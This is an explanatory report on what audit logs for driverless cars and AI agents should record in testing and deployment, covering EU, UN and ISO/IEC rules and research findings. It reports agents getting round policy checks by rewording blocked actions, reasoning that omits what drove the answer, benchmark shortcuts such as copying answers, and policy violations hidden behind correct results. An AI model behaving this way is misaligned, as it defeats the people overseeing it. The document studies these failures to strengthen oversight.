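# Recording and auditing the decisions of autonomous systems, in testing and in deployment

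## What an audit log is for, and how testing differs from deployment

An audit log is a record of an autonomous system's decisions and actions. An organisation keeps it so that someone else can later establish what happened, whether the rules allowed it and who was responsible. Autonomous systems include driverless cars, robots and software agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose their next step and then carry it out by calling other software. An employee can usually explain a mistake, but a car may offer no explanation and a software agent's explanation is only more generated text, so investigators depend on the log.

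Lawmakers have begun to demand such records. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime (quoted in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, 2026). In June 2026 a UN vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. Every such vehicle must carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which records whether the automated system was in control and what it did (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The technical standards for AI logging were still unfinished that month, when Smith reported that the international standard had reached its final-draft stage and its European counterpart the enquiry stage (*Two standards, one architecture*, 2026).

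### What counts as a decision

Suppose a driverless car carrying passengers through a city turns right at a junction, brakes late and hits a cyclist. The new UN regulation covers cars of this kind. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185. Regulators call the whole job of driving the dynamic driving task, which GlobalAutoRegs defines as the real-time operational and tactical functions required to operate a vehicle. Operational functions are moment-to-moment steering, accelerating and braking. Tactical functions are choices such as when to change lane or whether to give way.

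The draft international logging standard from ISO/IEC (2025) describes decisions as discrete choices or actions, such as approving a transaction or triggering an alert, which a system takes alone or with a person's involvement. A self-driving car's choice to give way to a cyclist fits this description, but steering fits it badly, because the car adjusts its wheels continuously and nobody will ask about a single adjustment. The log's designer therefore has to decide how to divide continuous activity into events. The draft European standard, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), defines an event as a change of state or of circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur, such as a car failing to brake. But software can log a missing action only if someone specified beforehand what the car should have done. Otherwise, an investigator has to infer the omission from the sensor readings in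 the log.

The second example comes from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed information it should not have. The agent affects the world only by calling tools, so its behaviour is already divided into steps. Nian and colleagues would record the steps that matter to some policy (tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and tasks handed to other agents) and leave out most of the model's internal states.

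Failed attempts belong on that list. In a fuller version of the story, the agent first tried to send a different email. A policy check blocked it, the agent changed the content, and a person approved the second attempt. If the log showed only the database query and the sent email, the auditor could not tell whether the email was an ordinary message or a retry that had got round the check.

The human approval is also a decision. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for running agents, would record the approver's identity and authority, the information they saw, what they decided and when, and any changes they made. The information they saw is easy to forget, but it matters because a manager who saw only a two-line summary of the email did not meaningfully approve its attachment.

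### Logs, traces and audit questions

The ISO/IEC draft defines a log as a store of information about a system's events. Its basic unit is the entry, which typically has a timestamp, a label for the component that produced it, a code for the type of event, and the data themselves. A run is one complete task or trip, such as one journey by the car or one customer request that the agent handles. A trace is the linked record of all the steps in one run.

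Entries from the same run need to be linked deliberately, because a busy system writes entries from many runs into the same store. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a scheme for agents that delegate to one another, in which every entry carries identifiers for the whole workflow, its own task, and the task that called it. If agent A asks agent B to delete a file, an investigator can follow the third identifier from the deletion back to A. In the car, a trip number and a shared clock can link entries from the cameras, the planning software and the brakes.

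An audit question is one that someone must be able to answer from the log, such as "Did a person approve this email?" or "Was the automated system driving when the car hit the cyclist?" The question should come before the record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* formally requires the auditor to fix the claim to be checked before reading any entry. Otherwise, an organisation could choose a question that its log happens to answer well.

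Nian and colleagues allow three results when an auditor checks a rule against a log. The system complied, it violated the rule, or the record is not enough to decide. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the rule is undecidable however many events the log holds. For example, ten million entries about sent emails cannot show whether anyone approved them if the log has no field for approvals. The proof is simple, as they admit, but it matters a great deal to designers because no one can add the missing field after an incident.

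### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is a property of the system, which must produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is the work of examining that evidence. In the email case, a log with an approval field helps make the agent auditable, and the compliance officer who spends an afternoon reading the trace is auditing it.

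Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by their definitions, since an auditor with no evidence can determine nothing. Whether auditability is enough is more contentious. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that more observability can make an accountability gap look closed even though nobody has gained the authority to intervene or obtain a remedy. The injured cyclist may have no access to the car's trace or be unable to read it. On this view, evidence counts towards accountability only when it connects the action and the responsible actor to a procedure through which people can question the action and change its consequences.

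That is a more demanding idea of accountability, and probably closer to what the cyclist wants. A log designer cannot provide it alone, but can provide evidence good enough for the people who will judge the case. *When Agents Act Unwatched* usefully advises that the forum using the evidence should set the standard for what is sufficient, regardless of how much data the system can retain.

### Why engineers' telemetry is not enough

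Most systems already produce telemetry, the measurements that engineers use to find faults and keep a service running. For the email agent, telemetry might show that a call to the mail server succeeded, how long the call took and how much text the model processed. An engineer can use these measurements to fix a slow server, but a compliance officer can't use them to determine whether the agent had permission to send the email.

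Several recent proposals distinguish audit records from engineering logs in similar ways. According to *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), traditional telemetry covers the resources a system used, while an agent's record must also cover why it acted and whether it was allowed to. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) criticises the common practice of tagging part of an engineering log "for compliance" and treating the result as an audit log. It calls for one fixed format for all records, one record for every decision, protection that reveals tampering, and enough structure to reconstruct a decision when some information is missing. The *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) finds that commercial tracing tools describe execution in detail but do not establish whether the evidence about a particular decision is sufficient.

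These are design arguments, and their agreement is weaker evidence than a trial would be. Nian and colleagues concede that they have not yet carried out a complete audit, from record to verdict, on any deployed system. Still, the email case makes the argument persuasive, because the missing information (who gave approval and under which rule) is rarely needed to find faults.

An audit log can use the same infrastructure as ordinary monitoring. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* would carry audit data over OpenTelemetry, a standard that engineers already use for monitoring. It reserves the term "audit record" for evidence with rules on how long to keep it, who may read it and how to protect its integrity. The strength of that evidence also depends on who wrote it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that an agent's actions may leave no trace outside the agent's own log, and that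 agents often record their own approvals. An entry that reads "approved by manager" is weak evidence if the agent wrote it and the approval system has no matching entry.

### From simulation to full deployment

A test environment is any setting in which people run the system to assess it. Deployment is the system's use for its real purpose, among people who are not taking part in a test. For cars, regulators have laid out the steps between the two. *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), a guide from the French transport administration (DGITM), lists simulation, test tracks and open-road testing, followed by an audit and monitoring in operation. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal for a UN global technical regulation, also combines virtual, track and real-world tests with monitoring and reporting after deployment. Developers of software agents can follow a similar path, starting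 with simulated tools and moving to an isolated computer (a sandbox), then a trial with staff who watch each action, and then a release to a few customers.

The table gives the typical pattern. Individual projects will differ, especially in the number of runs.

| Setting | Runs | Who is affected | Who holds the data | What the log must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Often very many, and cheap to repeat | Nobody outside the project | The developer | Which software version met which situation, and how it responded |
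| Isolated sandbox | Few to many | Nobody, provided the isolation holds | The developer or an outside evaluator | What the agent attempted, including blocked actions, and that nothing got out |
| Closed track | Few, and costly | Test staff | The manufacturer or test laboratory | How the car performed each planned manoeuvre |
| Supervised trial among real people | Few to moderate | Participants, supervisors and bystanders | The developer, often with a host organisation | Who was in control, and when and why a supervisor stepped in |
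| Limited release | Many | Paying customers and the people around them | The developer and the organisation using the system | That the system stayed within the limits of the release, and which failures testing had missed |
| Full deployment | Very many | The general public | Several companies, each with a part | What happened in one disputed case, whether the rules allowed it and who was responsible |

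The table runs from logs that must prove how a system behaves in general to logs that must prove what it did on one occasion. An engineer at a test track wants to know whether this version of the car brakes for cyclists, while a court wants to know why one car did not brake for one cyclist on a particular evening. The CEN draft also requires logs under Article 12 to allow an authority or the system's provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

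Deployment also changes who holds the records. A developer who runs a simulation can hold every record of it, but after release there may be no single company that holds the full trace. European law distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and markets it, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. The email agent's deployer may hold the customer records and the approvals while a model supplier holds the prompts. Nian and colleagues add that staff routinely copy an agent's output into tickets and reports, which loses the data about its origin.

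### Why tests favour full records and deployment forces selection

Developers have good reason to record nearly everything during testing. Most physical and supervised tests have few runs, and simulated runs are easy to repeat. Tests are meant to find unfamiliar failures, and a developer who records only the expected ones will lose the evidence of the others. A test also usually involves few outsiders, so a detailed record reveals information about few people.

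An audit log can be easy to keep in a small trial. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) describes a trial in which one of the researchers ran a sleep-support agent on their own behavioural data. Each run saved a log of the period examined, the amount of data available, the reminders that the agent reviewed, its decision on each one and its reasoning. The log could also include changes to settings and any errors. Storage and consent were hardly problems, because the researcher was the only participant. The log still had a weakness, because it recorded the agent's stated reasoning, which may not be what produced the decision.

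Deployment reverses most of these conditions. Runs are numerous, the people in the records are customers and passers-by, and serious failures are rare. A complete log also becomes a valuable target for attackers because, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes, it may contain the full task, the agent's intermediate reasoning and personal data that the agent retrieved. The ISO/IEC draft acknowledges that logging can also slow the system down. The operator therefore has to choose what to keep, and crude selection is likely to miss the runs an auditor most needs. If a company keeps full traces of a random 1 per cent of runs, it has only a 1 per cent chance of having the full trace of any given serious accident.

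*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where user consent determines what is recorded. Its operators always collect usage figures for each user, such as the number of messages and the duration of tool calls. They collect traces, which contain the text of prompts and the details passed to tools, only from users who have opted in. The sign-up tour has no preselected answer, and if the software cannot read a user's setting, it treats this as a refusal. This protects users well, though if a user has declined, the usage figures can show that the agent was active but not what the user asked it to do. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* bases recording on risk instead, with standard traces for low-risk operations and much fuller, tamper-evident records for high-risk ones. Under this approach, an email agent would record little about a calendar lookup and a great deal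 about a message that contains customer data.

According to the ISO/IEC draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and real needs often emerge only after deployment. Developers will therefore need to revise their choice of what to log, even if it seemed sensible at release. A limited release with few runs may justify almost as full a record as a test.

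Some tests also lack the features that make full recording harmless. A driverless car on a supervised road trial films pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers who never agreed to take part. They cannot tell the trial from deployment, and they have the same claim to privacy in both. Software tests can also affect outsiders, because an agent with a working internet connection can send real messages or enter real systems during an evaluation, as incidents in 2026 demonstrated. The developer then needs a record of every external action, reliable enough for an injured third party to use, even though the run was meant only as a test.

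## Choosing which decisions and details to record

To choose what an audit log records, a designer can first list the questions an audit should answer and the actions that each question concerns, then work out which fields an investigator would need for each action, and finally mark the records that the system must never drop. A designer who starts instead from what the software already emits has an easier task, but won't find out which questions the log can answer until somebody asks one.

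### From questions to fields

The question "Did a person approve this email?" concerns two actions, the approval and the sending. Besides the details of the approval, the investigator needs both the text that the manager saw and the text that went out, because the agent might have changed the email after the manager approved it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, offers a good checklist for the third step. It covers whose authority the agent used for each tool call, for what task, through which chain of delegation, on which target, within what limits and with what evidence. Each item can become a field in the record. The review also separates the path of authority from the path of information. For example, an agent may be allowed to read an inbox, but strangers can write to it and may hide instructions in their emails. If one of those emails led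 the agent to send customer records to an outside address, the permission fields alone would look normal, so the investigator would also need to know what the agent had read before it acted.

The table applies the four steps to both running examples.

| Audit question | Actions concerned | Fields needed | May the system drop the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a person approve this email? | Approval, sending | Approver, authority, decision, time, text shown, text sent | Never |
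| Had a policy check blocked an earlier version? | Every attempt to send, every check | Text, recipient, rule applied, result, link to the next attempt | Never |
| Which customer records did the agent use? | Database queries | Query, identifiers of the records returned, task | Perhaps, if the run had no outside effect |
| Was the automated system driving when the car hit the cyclist? | Changes of control | Who or what had control, time, reason for the change | Never |
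| Why did the car brake late? | Detection, braking request, brake response | Camera images, detected objects, requested and actual braking, shared clock | Yes, for uneventful driving |
| Which software made the decision? | Updates, changes of settings | Version, settings, time, who authorised the change | Never |

The list of fields should also specify how precise each timestamp must be. A manager's approval needs a time to the nearest second or so, while a braking request and the brakes' response may be a fraction of a second apart. The draft international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), leaves the precision to the designer, who must suit it to the type of event and justify the choice.

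The same draft requires technical documentation to justify the criteria for which events are relevant and which are logged, explain any limits due to memory, storage or privacy, and specify what the system does if its log memory fills up. This documentation is worth writing even where no law requires it, because investigators who find a field missing after an incident will want to know whether someone left it out deliberately or forgot it.

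### Records that the system may never drop

A deployed system usually can't keep every record, so the designer has to exempt some from sampling (keeping only a chosen fraction) and from early deletion. A sensible approach is to exempt a record if losing it could change the verdict on what the rules allowed or who was responsible, and if no one could recover the information elsewhere.

Irreversible actions pass this test easily. Nobody can unsend an email, and the recipient's copy doesn't show why the agent sent it. Changes of permission, model or configuration also pass, because they are rare and each one affects every later run. Configuration should include files that influence the agent's behaviour, as well as the settings page. When Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, they found an add-on that instructed the agent to edit a memory file that influences its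 long-term behaviour. An investigator with only the official change history would not know about such an edit.

Handovers between a person and a machine can decide who is liable. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, explain that in Great Britain, if the DSSAD (the car's recorder for automated driving) confirms that the automated system was in control, the company authorised to put the system on the road is liable, not the person in the car. They propose logging requests for the person to take over, along with any action by the system to prevent a takeover that it assessed as unsafe. ISO/IEC notes that whoever receives control may not then use it, so the log also needs the driver's steering and braking inputs.

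Approvals and overrides also shift responsibility towards a particular person, who has a strong interest in an accurate record. Blocked attempts and retries are easier to leave out of the record, because a failed call looks harmless to an engineer once a later one has succeeded. Nian and colleagues find that current traces rarely represent retries, approvals and handoffs as identifiable phases. They also argue that a blocked action still needs an explanation, in reply to the objection that blocking harmful actions matters more than auditing them.

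Keeping every retry in full would be wasteful. An agent might repeat a request fifty times because a server is down. If the request stayed the same, it is enough to record the number of retries and the reason for them. If the agent changed the text, the recipient or the tool between attempts, the log should keep each version, because the change may be how the agent got past a check.

### Five conditions for a usable audit

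Once the designer has a list, they need a way to check the log against it. Nian and colleagues start with the verdict an auditor wants to reach. The verdict has to identify the action, its context, whether the action complied with a rule, who was responsible, and what guarantees that nobody altered the record. They derive one condition from each part, and for most conditions they include measures of how much evidence exists and how good it is.

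Action recoverability covers the action itself. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the average share of necessary fields that survive for each recorded action. A log that notes every database query but omits what the agent asked for and what came back has perfect coverage but poor fidelity.

Lifecycle coverage measures how much context a log captures, as a share of phases such as a first attempt, a block, a retry and an approval. A second measure, the gap burden, adds up the length of the missing phases. It is needed because a log that captures 90 per cent of phases could be missing one step or a thousand.

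Policy checkability is the share of rules for which an auditor can tell from the log whether the system complied. A secondary measure is the delay between a violation and its detection. Responsibility attribution is the share of actions for which the log preserves the whole chain from the software that acted back to the person who started the task. Evidence integrity has four levels, from a log that anyone can edit unnoticed to one with digital signatures that an outsider can verify.

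A run counts as auditable if it meets the thresholds that the organisation has set for these measures. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they give no guidance on where to set them. The coverage rate has a more basic problem, because its denominator comes from a list of relevant actions that the deployment supplies. An organisation that forgets to list approvals can score 100 per cent without recording any approvals. The rate shows whether the software follows the list, but the audit questions are still needed to establish whether the list is right.

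An auditor can determine whether a system followed a rule only if the log entries bearing on that rule together preserve every field the rule needs. If one of those fields is missing, the auditor cannot check that rule or any other rule that needs the same field from the same entries.

### The email agent with and without approval data

Suppose the email run has five relevant steps, and an auditor needs five fields for each. The steps are a database query, a request to an outside service, a first email that a policy check blocked, a manager's approval of a revised email, and the sending of that email. The table compares four possible logs of the run, using invented figures and the definitions above.

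| What the log holds | Action coverage | Record fidelity | Did a check block an earlier version? | Did a person approve the text that went out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full entries for the query and the sent email only | 40% | 100% | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Full entries for every step except the approval | 80% | 100% | Yes | Undecidable |
| All five steps, but the approval entry does not identify the approved text | 100% | 96% | Yes | Undecidable |
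| All five steps with all fields | 100% | 100% | Yes | Yes |

The third log contains 24 of the 25 fields, or 96 per cent, but an auditor cannot tell from it whether the manager approved the email that the customer received or some other draft. Averages hide this sort of gap, so a designer should check each audit question separately and treat the percentages as a rough guide.

Field names also matter, because the proof by Nian and colleagues pools the fields from all the relevant entries. If the designer calls the field "text" in every entry, the sent email will supply it, and the log will appear to have everything the rule requires even though the approval entry isn't tied to any particular text. A log must contain every required field before anyone can decide whether the rule was followed, but having them all doesn't guarantee that they can. Separate fields called "text approved" and "text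 sent" would show that the approved text is missing.

A blank approval field is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody approved the email, that the email needed no approval, or that the approval system failed to write its entry. Nian and colleagues discuss a similar ambiguity for whole phases, and suggest that resolving it may require explicit markers at the start and end of each phase. The email agent's software could record "approval requested" before it waits for the manager, and then "approved", "refused" or "timed out".

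Even the fourth log is not enough to settle the customer's complaint that the email disclosed information it should not have. The framework covers structural rules that software can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Whether a paragraph reveals too much about someone depends on what it means, and Nian and colleagues leave that problem open. A person will have to read the email, so the log must include its text or point to a copy that will still exist then.

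Recording at this level of detail need not slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues report results from Aegis, software that members of their team developed to intercept each tool call before it runs. Aegis stores the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision, and it distinguishes allowed, blocked and pending calls. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, compared with the one to thirty seconds that a language model typically takes to respond. Aegis recorded the component that made the call, but not the full chain of delegation behind it. These are the developers' own measurements, and independent ones would be more convincing.

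### A minimum dataset for the car

A driverless car produces so much data that what it records must be chosen more strictly. The UK Department for Transport commissioned the Transport Research Laboratory, a British research company, to propose what the DSSAD should record. The department submitted the results to a UN working group in March 2025, according to the group's document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders and Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving*.

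Chen and Hynd describe how a team at TRL selected which data an automated vehicle should record. The team listed the available data that might be useful, and collision investigators helped to sort them into "must haves" and "nice to haves". The team then wrote a specification for each priority item, checked it against international standards, and devised plausible incidents to show why investigators would need it. These incidents serve the same purpose as audit questions, but the team devised them only after choosing the priority items. Starting from available data keeps the proposal practical, though it probably excludes data that no vehicle yet produces.

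The minimum dataset covers what the system perceived, what it requested and what the vehicle did. The car that turned right, braked late and hit a cyclist may have failed to detect the cyclist, detected the cyclist but requested braking too late, or requested braking in time but got a slow response from the brakes. The three kinds of data let an investigator tell these explanations apart. An ordinary event data recorder (EDR) may have no record of a collision with a cyclist because, as Chen and Hynd point out, EDRs typically record only crashes severe enough to deploy the airbags.

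Perception data should include camera images as well as the system's list of detected objects, because the list comes from the software whose performance is in question. If the cyclist is missing from the list, an investigator cannot tell from the list alone whether no cyclist was in view or the software overlooked one. Nor can the investigator tell whether an object listed as a parked motorcycle was really the cyclist. With an image, a person can check the list without trusting the car's software. Images have limits, since a camera can be dirty or dazzled, and the car may have relied mainly on radar or on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The object list is still useful because it records what the rest of the driving system had to work with.

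TRL's dataset leaves out planning, the stage at which the software predicts how other road users will move and chooses a path. The omission is defensible because regulators mainly want to compare what the car did with what it should have done, and they can do this without knowing which alternatives it considered. Manufacturers also organise planning in different ways, so a common format would be hard to write and might reveal commercial secrets. Chen and Hynd explicitly aimed to keep the recording burden on manufacturers low.

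Suppose that in the cyclist's case the images and the object list show that the car detected the cyclist four seconds before the collision but requested braking only one second before. The driving software is clearly at fault, but the record does not show whether it predicted that the cyclist would stop, treated the car as having priority, or calculated that the car could clear the junction in time. The distinction may not matter to a court, because the manufacturer is responsible in every case, but the engineers who have to prevent another collision need it because each explanation calls for a different repair.

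Engineers may be able to recover the planning by replay, running the same software again on the recorded inputs, but this needs the exact software version and much fuller sensor data than a minimum dataset is likely to hold. Omitting planning is defensible in a recorder that every manufacturer must fit, because its main purpose is to establish what happened and who was in control. It would be a poor choice for the manufacturer's own log, where a record of the chosen path and the predicted movements of nearby road users would be valuable.

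The division into perception, planning and action may not last. GlobalAutoRegs' list includes a March 2025 proposal from the European Commission on end-to-end driving systems, in which one neural network can turn sensor data into driving commands. Such a car may have no separate plan to record, and perhaps no object list either, which makes the camera images more important. According to UNECE's *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*, the working group has since moved its DSSAD guidance into the annexes of the UN's automated driving regulation. Manufacturers should take their binding requirements from the regulation and use TRL's work to understand why such data are useful.

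### Whether to record a model's stated reasoning

A software agent presents almost the opposite problem. Its reasoning often arrives as readable text that is easy to store but hard to trust.

The agent's reasoning text can still help an investigator. Nian and colleagues, citing work by Zhao (2026), observe that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so an investigator has to infer the connections. If the agent wrote that it included a customer's account number because the outside service had asked for it, the investigator can check whether the service's reply contained such a request. Reasoning text may also include plans that the agent rejected, which do not appear among its actions.

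There is good reason to be cautious about a model's explanation of its answer, because a fluent explanation can leave out something that affected the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Those models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

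Even if models described their reasons perfectly, their logs could still be wrong about what the user authorised. Li and Zhao (2026), whom Nian and colleagues cite, argue that the harm agents do lies in the gap between the authority an action uses and the authority the user granted, and that this gap is absent from the text the model sees. They use this to explain why training models to refuse harmful requests transfers poorly to agents, but it also applies to logs. An agent could sincerely write "the user has authorised this" and be wrong, and auditors can check the claim only against the permission records.

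It is sensible to record stated reasoning for consequential actions in a separate field and treat it as a lead for investigators. It should never replace an approval, a permission or a record of what the agent read. The log should also note whether the text is the model's full reasoning or a summary, since some suppliers return only summaries. For low-risk actions, the case for recording it is weak, because the text takes up space and may repeat personal data from documents the agent has read. Developers can check how far to trust their own agent's stated reasoning by repeating the hint experiment on it before release.

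### What European law and standards require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act leaves most providers of high-risk systems to work out which events to record. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), these systems must automatically log events that serve three purposes: detecting emerging risks or significant modifications, letting the provider monitor the system after it reaches the market, and letting the deployer oversee its operation. Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

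The provider now has longer to do so. High-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review that month, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. An agent that answers customers' emails will usually not be high-risk, but the same agent probably would be if it sorted job applications. The Act leaves cars largely to separate law on vehicle approval.

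ISO/IEC 24970, the international logging standard, gives a method where the article is vague. It makes risk the basis for deciding which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which it should log. Its triggers for logging come from normal operation (software errors, unusual inputs, users' requests), automated monitoring (attacks, bias, drift in the model's performance) and human oversight. The logging frequency can change with the situation, for example rising during a cyberattack. According to VDE's summary of the 2025 draft, error records must include retries, fallbacks and escalation to a person, which fits the email case.

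The European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects this method to the Act. VDE reports that the standard distinguishes changes inside the system, such as sensor values or performance, from changes outside it, such as new users or a new environment. It also covers which events providers and deployers need for their monitoring, and what the instructions for use must explain. According to Smith, the international standard contains the technical foundations and the European one maps them onto the law. That mapping can give a provider who follows the European standard a presumption of conformity with the Act.

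Neither standard was final as of the latest notices, although the international one had reached its final draft. The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), opened for public comment on 28 May 2026. It is still listed in the catalogue as not harmonised, so following it does not yet provide the legal presumption. Designers can use both drafts as checklists now, but should expect details to change.

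### Failures in the work between people and AI

Logs that meet all these requirements may still describe the software much better than the work done with it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that for high-risk work shared between people and AI, logging the usual system events (inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors) is not enough to comply with Article 12. Many serious failures come from confusion over roles, poor delegation, oversight that exists only on paper, or misunderstandings that nobody repairs, and they can happen even when no single output is wrong.

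The paper proposes a minimum set of additional records: transfers of authority, the role the organisation declared for the system and the role the system played in practice, the points at which a person exercised oversight, attempts to correct a misunderstanding, signs of whether the participants had a shared understanding of the task, and who owned the final decision. In the paper's invented hiring example, an employer declares that its software only advises recruiters, but the recruiters accept every ranking without opening an application. An ordinary log would show a recommendation followed by a human decision each time. Recording the declared role alongside the observed one could show that the software was effectively choosing whom to interview.

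The paper also discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about claiming a bereavement fare. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this. The chatbot's words were not hard to establish, but the parties disputed whether the customer could reasonably rely on them and who was responsible for them, which depends on the role the airline had given the chatbot.

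This reading of Article 12 is contestable. The article covers events that the system records automatically, and software cannot directly observe a recruiter's failure to think about a ranking. The European standards also treat record-keeping and human oversight separately. Human oversight has its own document, Part 3 of the same series, which was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). An invented workflow and one court case cannot show how often the extra records would change an auditor's conclusion.

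The practical argument is stronger, at least for records that software can capture easily. The email agent's approval screen could log whether the manager opened the attachment, whether they edited the draft, and how long the request was open. If a manager approved sixty emails in ten minutes without opening an attachment, the approval field would show only sixty approvals, but the extra records would give an auditor good reason to doubt that anyone had reviewed the emails. Keeping these records also means monitoring the manager, and a short viewing time does not prove carelessness, because an experienced person may need only a few seconds for a routine message. An organisation should decide in advance which audit question each record will help to answer, and tell its staff that it keeps these records.

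## Recording in test environments

A deployed system often saves detailed data only when a trigger fires. A trigger is a condition set in advance, such as a detected collision. Developers can't rely on triggers in tests, because they can't write one for a failure they haven't foreseen. Suppose the email agent, during a sandbox test, pastes a customer's medical complaint into a query to an outside service. If the software saved details only when an email went to the wrong address, the log would show an ordinary successful run. With a full trace, the developers could still find the leak months later, after hearing about a similar failure elsewhere.

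### What a pass or fail score hides

Most tests of software agents end in a score that doesn't show how the agent achieved it. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues read hundreds of logs from benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing systems) and checked the patterns they found against reports from safety organisations. They conclude that reporting only outcomes threatens a test's internal and external validity and its value as a safety evaluation.

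Internal validity is how well a score reflects the ability that the testers wanted to measure. On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, some agents found the later fix in the project's version history. Web-browsing agents found a benchmark's answers online and copied them. Scores can also be too low. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research group, installed software packages that were missing from a cybersecurity test environment, and that alone raised performance by 10 per cent. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it had underestimated some models because the test counted their refusals as inability.

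External validity is how well performance in a test matches usefulness in real work. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that maintainers of the software in SWE-bench would reject nearly half of the solutions that passed. A test can also underestimate agents if it limits how many tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes) they can use. In one set of cybersecurity tests, agents kept improving as this limit rose to 50 million tokens.

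A safety evaluation can miss harmful steps when the final result is correct. In a study of web agents that had to follow a written policy, the agents violated the policy in nearly 40 per cent of the tasks they completed successfully. Similarly, the email agent could send the right answer without the manager's approval.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not remove the need for traces, because even careful designers cannot foresee every shortcut. They also reject the view that only results matter in the real world, because a test exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that depends on how it succeeded. Reading long traces is expensive, and the money might be better spent on more test runs. This is a reasonable argument against analysing every trace but a weak one against recording them, because a developer can store a trace now and decide later whether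 to read it.

### What to keep from each test

Kirgis and colleagues divide an agent's test log into inputs, execution and outputs. The table expands their list and gives the equivalents for a car.

| Part of the test | Software agent | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Full instructions, policies the agent had to follow, instructions to any simulated user | Scenario, including the road layout, weather and planned movements of other road users |
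| The system | Model version, settings, system prompt, tools, limits on time and cost | Software and map versions, sensor calibration, vehicle settings |
| What it received | Every tool result, user message and error | Raw camera, radar and lidar data on a shared clock |
| What it did | Every model output and tool call, with reasoning text where available | Detected objects, predicted movements, chosen path, driving commands and the vehicle's response |
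| The surroundings | Files, databases and mailboxes before and after the run, and network traffic | Positions of other road users, measured from outside the car where possible |
| Human involvement | Approvals, corrections and decisions to stop the run | The safety driver's interventions, with the time, the control used and the reason |
| The verdict | Final answer, why the run ended, the grader's input, rubric and decision | Pass criteria, measurements and result |

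An agent's instructions are hard to capture in full because the benchmark, the model's supplier and the scaffold (the tools, prompts and control software around the model) may each add some. These instructions can conflict. In one evaluation, the benchmark's instructions were to abstain when unsure, while the scaffold's instructions encouraged the agent to return as much as it could. The log should therefore include both the separate instruction files and the complete text that reached the model, as far as the supplier discloses it.

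Recording the state of the test environment lets a tester check an agent's claims. If the email agent reports that it has deleted a draft, the tester can confirm this only by looking at the state of the mailbox. Network traffic is worth recording even in a sandbox, in case the isolation fails.

The grader also belongs in the log because it makes mistakes. It may be a program that compares the answer with a key, or another language model that follows a rubric (written instructions for judging). A model may judge the same answer differently on different occasions. If the log contains only the verdict, nobody can tell whether the agent or the grader was wrong.

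If a safety driver in a road test brakes because the car seems not to have detected a cyclist, nobody can observe whether the car would have braked a moment later. Engineers can estimate the answer in simulation, but only from detailed sensor data. The driver should also record the reason for braking soon afterwards, because the brake data look the same whether the driver saw a real danger or was just being careful.

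### The τ-Bench Airline study

Kirgis and colleagues tested their approach on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark from the software company Sierra. The agent plays an airline's customer service representative. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a policy document. The team examined runs by 13 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2.

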